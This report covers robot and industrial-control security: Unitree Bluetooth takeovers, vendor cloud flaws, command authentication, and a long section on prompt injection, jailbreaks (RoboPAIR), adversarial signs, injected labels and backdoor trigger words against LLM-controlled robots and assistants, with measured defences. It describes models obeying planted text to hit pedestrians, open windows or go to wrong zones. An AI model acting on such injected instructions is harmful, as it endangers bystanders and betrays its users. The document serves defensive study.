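Many robots have no screen or keyboard, so the owner's phone sends them the Wi-Fi network name and password over Bluetooth. On 20 September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that anyone within Bluetooth range could use this setup step to take full control of several robots made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

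Unitree had encrypted the setup messages, but every robot used the same built-in key, which was already public. The robots also acted on the messages without checking their contents.

A robot can send Bluetooth messages as well as receive them, so the researchers warned that one hijacked robot could take over others within range, which could then do the same. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot. In December 2025, Chinese researchers at the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai used a hijacked robot to take over another that had no network connection, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Keeping a robot off the internet is therefore not enough to isolate it. A staged demonstration cannot show how far such an attack would spread among robots in ordinary use, where many would be out of range or switched off.

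The same month, a researcher from the security company Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, reports that after about a minute the robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the journalist swinging its fist. Darknavy's Xiao Xuangan explained that the attacker first gains remote control and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. The internal message bus matters because, if the motors accept orders from any software in the robot, an attacker needs only one weak external channel to control them.

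Unitree's handling of such reports has improved. Makris and Finisterre first wrote to the company in May 2025, and it stopped answering in July. Nine days after they went public, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes, and it set up a security department in the second half of that year. By the time another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published new ways to take over the G1 EDU, a variant of the G1, in August 2026, Unitree had already closed part of the route. It later paid him $6,700. The Hacker News could not confirm which firmware contained a full fix (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. has since reported that a version from 1 September blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it. He tested the attack's spread between two robots in one room.

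#### Vendor cloud services

Laflamme's attack also shows how a cloud service can make a sound key ineffective. Opening the setup link on a G1 EDU now required key material for that robot, but Unitree's cloud service gave it to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July 2026.

Home robots have had similar faults. Each Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity, but the certificates gave far too much access. A researcher who had bought two vacuums found that he could use the certificate from one to command the other, and could have commanded others in the same region of Shark's cloud service. He monitored one region for a day and saw about 674,000 vacuums that appeared to have the command feature, but he did not interfere with them. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed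 the fault by July 2026, and there was no sign that criminals had used it.

The lawnmower in IOActive's study had a cruder fault. Every unit contained the same login for the vendor's messaging server, and the testers found they could command 267 other mowers from one. Home robots have also been hijacked outside research: according to Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, a hacker used Ecovacs vacuums to broadcast obscenities and racial slurs.

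Vendors can repair a cloud service for every customer at once, and SharkNinja's customers did not have to install anything. But owners cannot inspect or repair such a service, and may not know it exists. In 2025 researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1, a robot dog. Strangers could control the robot if its owner had kept the default password.

#### Maintenance access and updates

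Engineers need kinds of access to a machine that its ordinary users do not have. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer interviewed by Qiao, says that Unitree often shipped its four-legged robots with remote login and low-level control open, because most went to researchers, educators and hobbyists who wanted to experiment. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before they sell a car, but the functions may still be on when a robot moves from a laboratory to a shopping centre.

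The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, warns that in one version of the control software, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without a login, watch the cameras and steer the robot. Another flaw let a stranger join the operator's session unnoticed. INCIBE lists no fix.

A buyer can learn little from a robot's country of origin about the channels through which it accepts commands. In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made mobile robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Ghost Robotics, which makes the Vision 60, is based in Philadelphia.

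The inventory should list updates separately because anyone who can replace a machine's software can change all its other behaviour, including how it checks commands. IOActive's window cleaner installed any firmware it received. The exoskeleton's firmware had only a checksum, a number calculated from the file to detect accidental damage. Anyone who deliberately alters the file can calculate a new checksum, so it gives no protection against tampering.

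### Checking who sent a command

Command authentication makes a machine act only on messages from a sender that can prove its identity. In the simplest version, the control centre and the pump controller hold the same secret key. The centre uses the key and the command "stop pump 2" to calculate a short code, then sends the command and the code. The controller repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right code, and changing "stop" to "start" in transit makes the original code wrong. Each message also needs a counter or timestamp, or an attacker could record a genuine command and send it again later.

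Encryption, which hides what a message contains, is a separate matter and usually less urgent in OT.

Keys should be unique to each device. If every robot has the same key, anyone who buys one robot and extracts its key can command the rest. If each key is unique, an extracted key exposes only one machine, and the owner can cancel that key. The owner also has to limit what each key permits. Shark's vacuums had unique certificates, but each certificate allowed its holder to do too much.

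The manufacturer signs each software update with a private key. The machine contains only the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one, so taking the machine apart does not help an attacker forge an update. The machine should also refuse versions older than the one it is running. A genuine old version still has a valid signature, so signing alone would not have prevented a downgrade like the one in Lviv.

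Authentication does not stop an attacker who takes over a computer that is allowed to send commands, because those commands will carry valid codes. In Lviv, according to Conway and Parsons, the attackers had obtained user credentials from the company's systems. Authentication on the controllers would have forced them to work through one of the few machines with a key. The attack would have been harder and left more traces, but it might still have succeeded.

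### What the remedies cost

New equipment can include all three remedies from the start, and they need little processing power by the standards of a modern robot. Adding them to old equipment costs more, because the sender and receiver must normally change together. Where these lack the memory for the calculations, the owner may have to replace both partway through their working lives. A cheaper option is to put a small device in front of the controller to check each command and forward only the valid ones. The cable between this device and the controller is unprotected, so both should sit in the same locked cabinet.

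Slow radio links are a further difficulty. At 1,200 bits a second, a 16-byte code on each command takes about a tenth of a second to send. A control centre that contacts 142 stations in turn over one such channel would need about 15 seconds more for every round, or 30 if the replies carry codes too. This is probably acceptable for sewage pumps, but the same delay would be far too long for a person steering a robot. A shorter code takes less time but is easier to guess. The extra transmission also drains battery-powered sensors.

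Some vulnerabilities can't be fixed on existing hardware. Darknavy found that the handheld radio controller of Unitree's G1 used no encryption and only very weak authentication, and that an attacker could use it to steer other people's robots. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree replied that only the next generation of hardware could fix the problem. Until they replace the robot, owners have to assume that anybody within radio range can control it.

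Someone also has to manage the keys. When a technician replaces a broken controller at night, the new one needs a key before the pump will run, and an expired certificate can lock out the rightful operator. Owners therefore need spare keys in a safe, a way to run the equipment locally without a key, and a list of who holds which keys. They should cancel a contractor's keys on the day the contract ends.

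Signed updates make the owner depend on the manufacturer, who has to guard the private key for as long as the machines are in service. If the company closes or loses the key, nobody can repair the software. Signing can also prevent owners from making repairs themselves. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that with Unitree's robots "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which owners could not do if the robots accepted only updates signed by Unitree. A buyer can ask for a machine that lets the owner add a signing key, though that key needs the same protection as the manufacturer's.

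The easiest remedy is to close channels that nobody uses. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. A site can also disable remote logins left over from installation and cloud accounts it never needed. Owners should check again after each software update, which can turn a channel back on.

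## Instructions that reach a machine through its AI model

In Maroochy Shire and Lviv, the controllers accepted commands from unauthorised senders because nothing in a message proved who had sent it. Secret keys would have largely fixed this, since a command to a pump has a fixed format and comes from a short list of senders. A robot that runs on a language model can also receive instructions through a channel that keys do not protect. The model receives a mixture of the manufacturer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the robot has just read or heard, and it works out what to do from the content. If the robot's camera picks up a sentence written on a cardboard box, the model may treat it as an order, even if the link from the camera is perfectly secure.

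### Who has to be where

Prompt injection, jailbreaks and doctored sensor data are all attacks on a model through its inputs, but they require the attacker to be in different places.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Where the attacker has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Puts words where the model will read or hear them, so that it takes them for its user's instructions | Anywhere from which something can reach the machine's view, hearing, inbox or web searches |
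| Jailbreak | Asks, as a user, for something the model's training or rules forbid | At the machine's microphone, app or account |
| Doctored sensor input | Changes the signal, so that the machine perceives something that is not there | Near the sensor, or already inside the machine's network |

In a prompt injection, the camera and the text recognition work correctly, but the model wrongly gives the words command authority, as Liu and colleagues put it. With doctored input, the signal itself contains the error. A better camera may therefore help against some doctored images, but it does not help against a misleading sign and may make the sign easier to read.

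The categories can overlap. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes text on a wall that gets a robot to break its safety rules, as a jailbreak would, without anyone speaking to the robot. For a defender, the attacker's position matters more than the name of the attack, because the position determines whether a locked door or a login would have helped.

A jailbreak is also not always a takeover. An owner who jailbreaks a robot dog to make it do something its maker forbids is misusing it, but nobody else has gained control. It is a takeover if a visitor does the same, or if a warehouse worker who may send a robot for crates gets it to push over a shelf, because someone without authority over that action has decided what the machine does.

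Some attackers may act before the machine is delivered. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, reports on a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes a robot's model change its plan when particular words appear. Protection against this starts with the model's supplier and with signed updates.

### RoboPAIR and the hostile user

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known jailbreak of robots. The researchers built RoboPAIR, which uses one language model to keep rewording a harmful request until the robot's model complies. They tried it on three platforms that gave the attacker different amounts of access. They could see everything in Nvidia's Dolphins, a self-driving model, including its internal values. They knew the design of a wheeled Clearpath Jackal, whose planner was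 OpenAI's GPT-4o, but could not alter its lower-level controls. They could only talk to a Unitree Go2 robot dog, which used GPT-3.5.

For each platform, the researchers chose seven harmful actions, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each five times. When they asked directly, Dolphins complied in 5 of 35 trials, the Jackal in 1 and the Go2 in 3. With RoboPAIR, all three complied in all 35 trials.

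*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, objects that such methods need a lot of computing and considerable access to the target. The computing is a weak barrier, because simpler methods that the researchers tried for comparison succeeded in at least 30 of 35 trials on every platform. The need for access is a stronger barrier. On the Go2, the attacker had to give voice commands through the robot's phone app, so a stranger without the phone would have needed another way in.

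The figures are weak evidence about current robots, because OpenAI has since replaced both models and the Dolphins trials only produced driving plans for short video clips, without moving a car. But a newer model would not necessarily fix one problem in the Go2's design. Unitree let the robot's AI model, the component that the attacker was talking to, call a function that switched off obstacle avoidance, and the researchers got the robot to use it.

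The researchers informed the three manufacturers before publishing. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that none of them replied to requests for comment.

### The calendar invitation

In 2025 an attacker opened the windows of a flat remotely by planting text for an AI assistant to read. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) examines the assistants that Google builds on its Gemini models, which can read a user's calendar and email and control devices at home. The attacker sends the victim an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation that contains hidden instructions. These take effect only after the victim asks the assistant an ordinary question, such as what meetings are coming up. The assistant then reads the invitation, and the invitation's text enters the same conversation as the user's own requests.

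The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios, all on their own accounts and devices. In three of them the assistant opened windows, turned on a boiler or switched lights. Others deleted calendar events, sent out the contents of emails or started a video call that filmed the user. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. Attackers can send invitations to thousands of homes from another country, but to mislead a robot with a sign they must get the sign to the right place.

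They rated each of the 14 scenarios for harm and likelihood on a scale adapted from car security, and ten scored high to critical. Opening the windows was in the top group because a burglar could climb in. These ratings depend on judgement, but the demonstrations ran on products that the public was using.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In June it announced that it had deployed several. The assistant now asks for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, treats web links more strictly and uses classifiers trained to recognise injected instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14. It also mentioned extensive internal testing but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the new defences stop.

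### Signs and labels

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a printed sign could instruct a vehicle through its vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together. They assumed that the attacker could not touch the vehicle or break into its software but knew its task and standing instructions, and could try out signs on the same model beforehand. They used a program to search for wording and appearance that worked across many pictures of a scene.

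In tests on images, the signs changed the decision in up to 95.5% of cases for a drone tracking a car, 81.8% for a driving system and 72.8% for a drone choosing a landing place. The researchers then ran the landing task as a continuous flight in a simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof, but with a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs.

They also built a small robotic car and parked another vehicle in front of it, so the right decision was to stop. They put paper signs on the other vehicle or beside it. GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the vehicle and 93% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, an openly available model, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk of a collision but still concluded that the sign made it safe to proceed.

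A hand-written sign would often have failed. In two of the paper's examples, the driving system ignored signs telling it to go on and stopped for pedestrians. With GPT-4o on the landing task, a sign with well-chosen words but plain colours worked in about a quarter of cases, and adjusting its appearance as well raised this to nearly three quarters. The attacker therefore needs to prepare and be able to query the same model, but needs no special equipment. English-speaking bystanders might not notice the sign, because Chinese and Spanish versions also worked.

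The experiment used general-purpose models without special training for driving, and the robotic car had no separate system to stop it before a collision. The experiment shows that a sign can change a model's decision, but a commercial vehicle with independent emergency braking might still have stopped. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the team plans to work on ways to authenticate written instructions and check that they fit the robot's mission.

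A demonstration with a physical robot followed in 2026. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes how the security company VicOne showed a robot dog a picture, which the dog had been trained to respond to with a heart gesture. When staff laid a flyer with words about fighting in front of the picture, the dog raised its fists. VicOne sells robot security and had trained the dog itself, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement.

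#### RIPA and its five models

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) used a simpler task and counted more carefully. A simulated wheeled robot read the label on an object and asked a language model whether to go to zone A or zone B. The label said A but also contained an injected instruction to go to B. Dorzhiev wrote three versions of the instruction and ran each 100 times on five models. One version openly countermanded the task, and the other two imitated the formatting of messages from the system. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot went to the wrong zone.

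| Model | Approximate size (billions of parameters) | Open countermand | Imitated system message | Imitated template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Larger models were not always more resistant. The 8-billion-parameter Llama resisted the open countermand every time, while its larger relative never did. Dorzhiev suspects that the smaller models had learned to reject phrases typical of such attacks, without learning that they should not take orders from a label. This would explain why instructions in a different format got through.

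A few trials can be misleading. DeepSeek fell for that version of the attack in all five earlier runs, but in only 61% of runs in the larger test. Even the 61% needs careful interpretation, because in 15 of the 39 runs counted as failed attacks, the model merely answered too late. RoboPAIR's results rest on five trials per action, so they are good evidence that the robots were vulnerable but poor evidence of the exact success rate.

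Spoken instructions also worked. Dorzhiev converted synthetic recordings of the same three instructions into text and gave the text to DeepSeek, which followed the instructions in 30, 30 and 29 of 30 runs, although the conversion had badly garbled one of the recordings.

Dorzhiev also sent false laser range readings over the robot's internal message bus. The software turned these into a description of the surroundings, and in all 90 runs DeepSeek turned or stopped for obstacles that did not exist. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with that much access could command the wheels directly. But false readings are harder to notice, because the robot's log shows a sensible reaction to an obstacle.

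All of this took place in simulation, with no safety filters beyond the models' own training.

### Whether better models solve the problem

A newer model might resist planted instructions better, but a more capable one is not automatically safer. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable on unfamiliar images because it reads text better, and the largest Llama Dorzhiev tested did worse than a small one. Neither result settles the matter. Dorzhiev tested only one model of each size, from several developers, and says his result proves only that size alone does not make a model resistant.

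Larger tests on software agents, which act on computers rather than in the physical world, support the same conclusion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attacks on 13 models. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most resistant model and 8.5% of the time against the least resistant. The success rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. *RAISED* (2026) reports that one recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, was hard to hijack in two standard tests even without added defences.

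The gap between these rates and Dorzhiev's 100% does not show that the problem has almost gone, because the tests measured different things. In the competition, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it, and the total number of attempts included many failed experiments. Dorzhiev's robot only had to go to the other zone. A model's safety training would not make it refuse such an innocent request, and much of what a hijacked warehouse robot could do wrong looks equally innocent.

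A low success rate also adds up over many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can make that many attempts with little effort by placing a sign at a busy crossing or sending an invitation to many homes.

An owner can still gain a good deal by choosing the model well, since the worst model in the competition let through about 17 times as many attacks as the best. It makes sense to ask the supplier for test results on injected instructions, rather than rely on a general intelligence score, and to ask again after the supplier changes the model.

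The way a machine presents outside text to its model also affects whether the model follows instructions in that text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested instructions that people had planted on real web pages. Over 5,200 runs, models followed them in a minority of cases, but much more often when software had reduced the page to plain text. Many robots also convert labels, speech and even sensor readings to plain text. Some models recognised a planted instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in a model's output does not mean that it will refuse.

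### What the defences achieved

Published defences act at different points between the camera and the motors. An owner should find out whether each one was tested against attackers who knew how it worked, because a test without such attackers mostly measures whether the defence stops attacks that were already known.

#### Separating trusted from untrusted input

Some developers mark outside text before it reaches the model, some filter out suspicious passages, and others train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. Dorzhiev built a filter for his robot that searched labels and speech for words and formats typical of attacks and for messages that named both zones. It passed some doubtful cases to a second language model. Before he added the filter, the attacks succeeded in an average of 83.5% of runs across the five models. The filter stopped all the known attacks.

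He then used the filter's rules to write 19 disguised instructions and tried each 30 times. The robot followed them in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%), all involving two instructions whose wording or spelling was not on the list. The first stage had passed these as harmless, so the second model never received them. Dorzhiev could add both to the list, but an attacker who knows the list can always look for another variation.

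The filter might also block legitimate commands. It blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone. The rule against naming both zone A and zone B would have blocked an ordinary instruction to carry a crate from one to the other.

Nassi and colleagues propose stricter separation within assistants. The part that reads the calendar would not share the calendar's full contents with the part that controls the house, and an assistant that had just read outside material could not start another function without permission. This would have made it much harder for planted text to control the windows. The researchers estimate that a full set of such measures would lower the risk of the window attack from critical to medium, but they did not test the measures by trying to break them.

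Burbano and colleagues doubt that identifying trusted speakers can work on public streets. A self-driving car has to respond to an unfamiliar road worker holding a sign, and a car that ignores all written text would be useless. They concede that authentication can work in closed settings with a known set of people. A warehouse is such a setting. Its owner can decide that nothing the camera sees counts as an instruction, and replace written labels with codes that a conventional program checks against a list of permitted destinations. The robot would lose some flexibility, but most warehouses have little need for robots that follow written instructions on boxes.

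#### Checking plans against explicit rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks what the robot is about to do and so doesn't depend on finding the injected text. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. A second language model uses the robot's map of its surroundings to turn these rules into precise constraints for the current place. This model never receives the user's request, so the request cannot influence it.

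The constraints are written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at each moment. If a person is standing in region 2, a constraint might be G ¬goto(region 2), where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". An ordinary program goes through the plan step by step to check that it obeys all the constraints. If it does, the robot carries it out; otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that obeys them.

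The researchers prove that every output of this last stage satisfies the constraints. The proof does not guarantee that the constraints are right, because a language model wrote them, and in some tests the model failed to treat a hammer as a possible weapon.

Tests of RoboGuard in simulated buildings covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, with ten phrasings of each and three types of surroundings, for 210 trials per attack. The RoboPAIR attack got the unprotected robot to carry out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. On a physical Jackal robot, 35 harmful requests succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

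The researchers then let RoboPAIR adapt to the defence. When it had access only to inputs and outputs, unsafe plans got through in 2.5% of trials. The rate was 2.9% when it also had the robot's map, 3.8% with the constraints, and 5.2% with both. This is better evidence than most defences have. But the same five people wrote the attack and the defence, and the attacker with full knowledge was RoboPAIR, a program designed for another purpose. A skilled human with weeks to study RoboGuard might do better.

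RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. If an attacker keeps the robot from detecting a person, the map contains nothing that would lead RoboGuard to forbid driving into them. RoboGuard's published tests all used hostile requests, not misleading signs or false sensor readings. Patel mentions a similar check, PROTEA, which looks for unsafe plans in robots whose models have been tampered with.

#### Limiting what the model can call

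A model can only use the functions that its designers connect to it. Dorzhiev's robot could choose between only a few movements, so the worst result of a successful injection was a trip to the wrong zone. The Go2's model could use many more functions, including the switch for obstacle avoidance. A model should not have access to any safety function, and a robot that only fetches crates doesn't need to accept new software through a conversation. Nassi and colleagues advise users to disable every assistant function they don't need.

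None of these studies measured how much such limits help, but the principle is sound because it does not rely on the model's judgement. But Robey and colleagues found that an attacker could build every harmful action in their Go2 tests from ordinary movements. Walking forward is dangerous when someone is in the way, so a list of allowed functions also needs limits on where and when the model may use them. Hardware limits on speed and force work even if the list is wrong.

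#### Asking a person

Google relies partly on having the assistant ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. This works for a window or a boiler, because people operate them rarely and a few seconds' delay does no harm. A person can't confirm every movement of a robot that chooses a new one several times a second, but could still approve the whole job or a single risky step, such as entering a room with people in it.

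The confirmation prompt should come from ordinary software and show the exact action, for example "open bedroom window". If the model writes the description, an injected instruction could change that too. Users who see frequent prompts learn to agree without reading. Nassi and colleagues left a countdown with a cancel button out of their estimate of the remaining risk, because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Google has not published results of testing its confirmations against attackers who knew about them.

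| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against attackers who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Dorzhiev's input filter | 83.5% of attacks succeeded before, none after | 10.2% succeeded |
| RoboGuard | 92.3% of unsafe plans went ahead before, 2.3% after | 2.5% to 5.2%, by the same team |
| Google's layered defences | Internal tests, no figures | None published |
| Separation proposed by Nassi and colleagues | Estimated, not tested | Not tested |
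| Filters and training proposed by Burbano and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested |

The two defences with reported figures guard against different attackers, so the percentages do not show which is better. Dorzhiev's filter stops a stranger's label from reaching the model, while RoboGuard stops a hostile user's request from reaching the motors. A site exposed to both attackers would need a defence at each point.

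### Models or ordinary flaws

Researchers disagree about whether AI-controlled machines fail mainly through their models or through ordinary flaws in the surrounding system. An owner who has paid for keys, updates and logins may therefore wonder whether to spend next on securing the model.

People who worry most about models can point to attacks that need no software flaw. The robotic car in Santa Cruz was working as designed when it followed the sign, and no operating system update would have prevented that. Nassi and colleagues believe, though they give no count, that by early 2025 applications built on language models had become more vulnerable to planted instructions than to classic programming errors. People already plant instructions on real web pages, so a machine that reads the web will encounter them even if nobody has targeted it.

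The argument for focusing on ordinary flaws is that strangers can already exploit them to control robots. The Hacker News reported that the takeover of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid started over Bluetooth and needed no AI model. Modern Robotics & A.I. described a database of flaws, most of which attackers could exploit without touching the robot. Anyone who gets in this way commands the motors directly and can stay for months, whereas a sign with instructions for the AI model works only while it is in view and only through actions the model can choose. Liu and colleagues found few studies of robots' networks and of the software that passes messages between their parts, so the larger number of papers on models is weak evidence that models are the greater danger.

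Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that both explanations are incomplete and that many failures arise where a model meets the physical world, for four reasons. A plan can make sense in words and still ignore friction or force. The same action can be safe in one position and dangerous in another. Small errors grow as each movement changes what the machine sees next. A series of steps that are each safe can also add up to an unsafe result. In their example, robots misread instructions such as "move quickly" and used too much force.

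Most of this concerns accidents, so it doesn't help an owner predict where attackers will get in, but it does help explain how much damage they could do once inside. Ma and colleagues also consider a single check before the robot acts insufficient, which is a serious objection to defences like RoboGuard. RoboGuard partly meets this objection by writing new constraints whenever the map changes. In one test, the robot began exploring with an empty map, found a person and then had to stay away from them. But RoboGuard's constraints describe places and actions, not momentum or grip, and its developers accept that other methods may suit those cases better.

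Most owners today should fix the ordinary flaws first, because these give an attacker more control, tools for exploiting them already exist, and the repairs are well understood. An attacker who can log in to a robot doesn't need to mislead its model with a printed sign. The order may be different for a machine that has good authentication but reads text from the public, such as a delivery robot or a home assistant with access to email. Its makers have closed the easier routes of attack, but its model still has to read that text.

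Incident reports may not settle the dispute, because a robot that follows a planted instruction sends its motors normal commands. An investigator who has only those commands will probably blame a software fault or a confused operator. In Maroochy Shire, engineers could not find the cause until they began recording the radio traffic. The equivalent record for a robot would list everything its model read or heard, the source of each item, and the actions that followed.

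## Separating networks and limiting remote access

Segmentation means dividing networks so that access to one part does not give access to the next. A factory password on a pump controller does little harm if outsiders can't send messages to the controller. Segmentation protects equipment that the owner can't fix, such as an old PLC with too little memory for encryption, and gives the owner time to repair the rest. It can also fail in ways a network diagram does not show. On 29 December 2025 attackers got through or around it at more than 30 energy sites in Poland, and CERT Polska, the national incident response team, has published two detailed reports on how they did it.

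### Zones, buffers and brokers

An owner starts by grouping equipment into zones. Each zone holds machines that need to exchange data and that would do similar harm if someone took them over. In a waterworks, the pump controllers and their operator interface might form one zone, the chemical dosing equipment another, and the office computers a third. The owner then lists the traffic that has to cross each boundary, such as the archive server's reading of tank levels every minute. A firewall, a device that filters traffic by rules, is set up to block everything else. Listing permitted traffic is safer than listing forbidden traffic, because the firewall then blocks anything the owner did not think of.

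Office staff often need data from the plant. A direct connection would let an infected office computer reach the controllers, so owners put a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone, between the two. The plant copies its data to a server in the buffer and the office reads it there, so no connection runs straight through. An intruder in the office would have to take over that server and then find a way from it into the plant. The buffer only helps if the two steps need different passwords.

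A one-way gateway goes further by making return traffic physically impossible. In a common design, an optical fibre joins a light source on the plant side to a light detector on the office side. An attacker with a stolen password cannot send a command back through the gateway, because the office side has no light source. Ordinary network software needs replies, so a small server on the plant side supplies them, and another on the office side rebuilds the data. The plant side gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it usually sends important ones more than once. Nobody can make repairs through such a gateway. Updates have to come in some other way, often on a laptop or memory stick, which can carry malware.

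Many sites need remote repair, since a small utility may have one engineer for dozens of unstaffed stations. Brokered remote access limits the danger by routing the technician through an intermediate computer in the buffer network, called a jump host, instead of allowing a direct connection to the equipment. The technician logs in to the jump host with at least two proofs of identity, such as a password and a physical security key, and someone at the plant approves the session. The jump host then opens a connection to the one machine that needs work, records what the technician does, and closes the connection at the agreed time. A stolen password alone is not enough to log in, and plant staff can easily refuse a request they were not expecting.

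### Controllers directly on the internet

Several well-known takeovers did not require attackers to defeat any of this, because the owner had put the controller on the open internet.

The Unitronics controllers that CyberAv3ngers attacked in November 2023 could be reached from the internet, and many had a default password or none. At the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the affected controller regulated pressure at a booster station. An alarm alerted the staff, who switched to manual operation, and customers kept their water. An attack on the same make of controller at a small rural water scheme in the west of Ireland left more than 150 households without water for two days.

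In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, western Norway, through a control panel that was open to the internet and had a weak password. The valve stayed fully open for about four hours before anyone noticed, releasing nearly 500 litres a second more than the required minimum, or about 7 million litres in all. The riverbed could carry many times that flow, so nothing flooded. In August, the head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. This was a takeover because the intruders chose what the valve did.

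The 2026 warning from the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies about Iranian-affiliated attackers mainly concerned PLCs made by Rockwell Automation. The attackers used the manufacturer's engineering software to connect to controllers exposed to the internet, which gave them the same access as an engineer. The agencies told owners to take the controllers off the internet. Many Rockwell controllers also have a key switch on the front, and in its "run" position the controller does not accept new programs over the network. This setting would have blocked the kind of program replacement that the agencies describe, though an intruder could still change some set points.

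Attackers are still looking for exposed equipment, as the August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers described. *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that attacks sent freezers to 50°C and that 13,000 European refrigeration systems remained vulnerable. Owners can easily check for this kind of exposure using search engines that catalogue devices that answer on the internet, although such a search would have found nothing at one of the Polish plants.

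### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attacks came during cold weather and snowstorms. Nobody asked for a ransom, and CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* compares the attacks to arson. Besides the energy sites in the table, the attackers hit a manufacturing company, apparently because it was easy to break into.

| Target | Way in | What the attackers damaged | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
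| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Remote-access devices that asked for only a password | Controllers, network equipment, some protective relays and operator interfaces | Electricity generation |
| Heat and power plant with nearly 500,000 customers | Remote-access accounts that asked for only a password | Some data on office computers and servers | Heat supply |
| Heat and power plant for 50,000 residents | A private mobile network and a factory password | Steam turbine and water treatment stopped, one controller wrecked | Supply to customers |

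#### The wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm feeds power into the grid through a substation, which usually has no staff. The grid operator monitors and controls it through a remote terminal unit, a small computer that passes readings and commands between the site and a control centre. At every substation the attackers entered, one device served as both the firewall and the entry point for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets a distant computer act as if it were on the local network. These devices accepted logins from anywhere on the internet and asked for only a password. Some had also gone long periods with serious software flaws, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords at many sites. The attackers erased the logs, so CERT Polska could not tell which of these weaknesses they had used.

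Many of the substations had separate network segments but relied on a single device to keep them apart. Once the attackers had administrator access to that device, they could reach every segment, and could have rewritten its rules if necessary.

The attackers then loaded corrupted firmware into some remote terminal units, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. At two sites they disabled relays that detect electrical faults. Most of these devices still had factory passwords. Some of the terminal units could have checked the manufacturer's signature on new firmware, but nobody had turned the check on, and a flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway. Where an operator interface computer had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it and left the machine undamaged. Their scripts appeared to work through the devices in order of network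 address and to stop working on a segment after a failure, so one device with its own password may have protected the ones after it.

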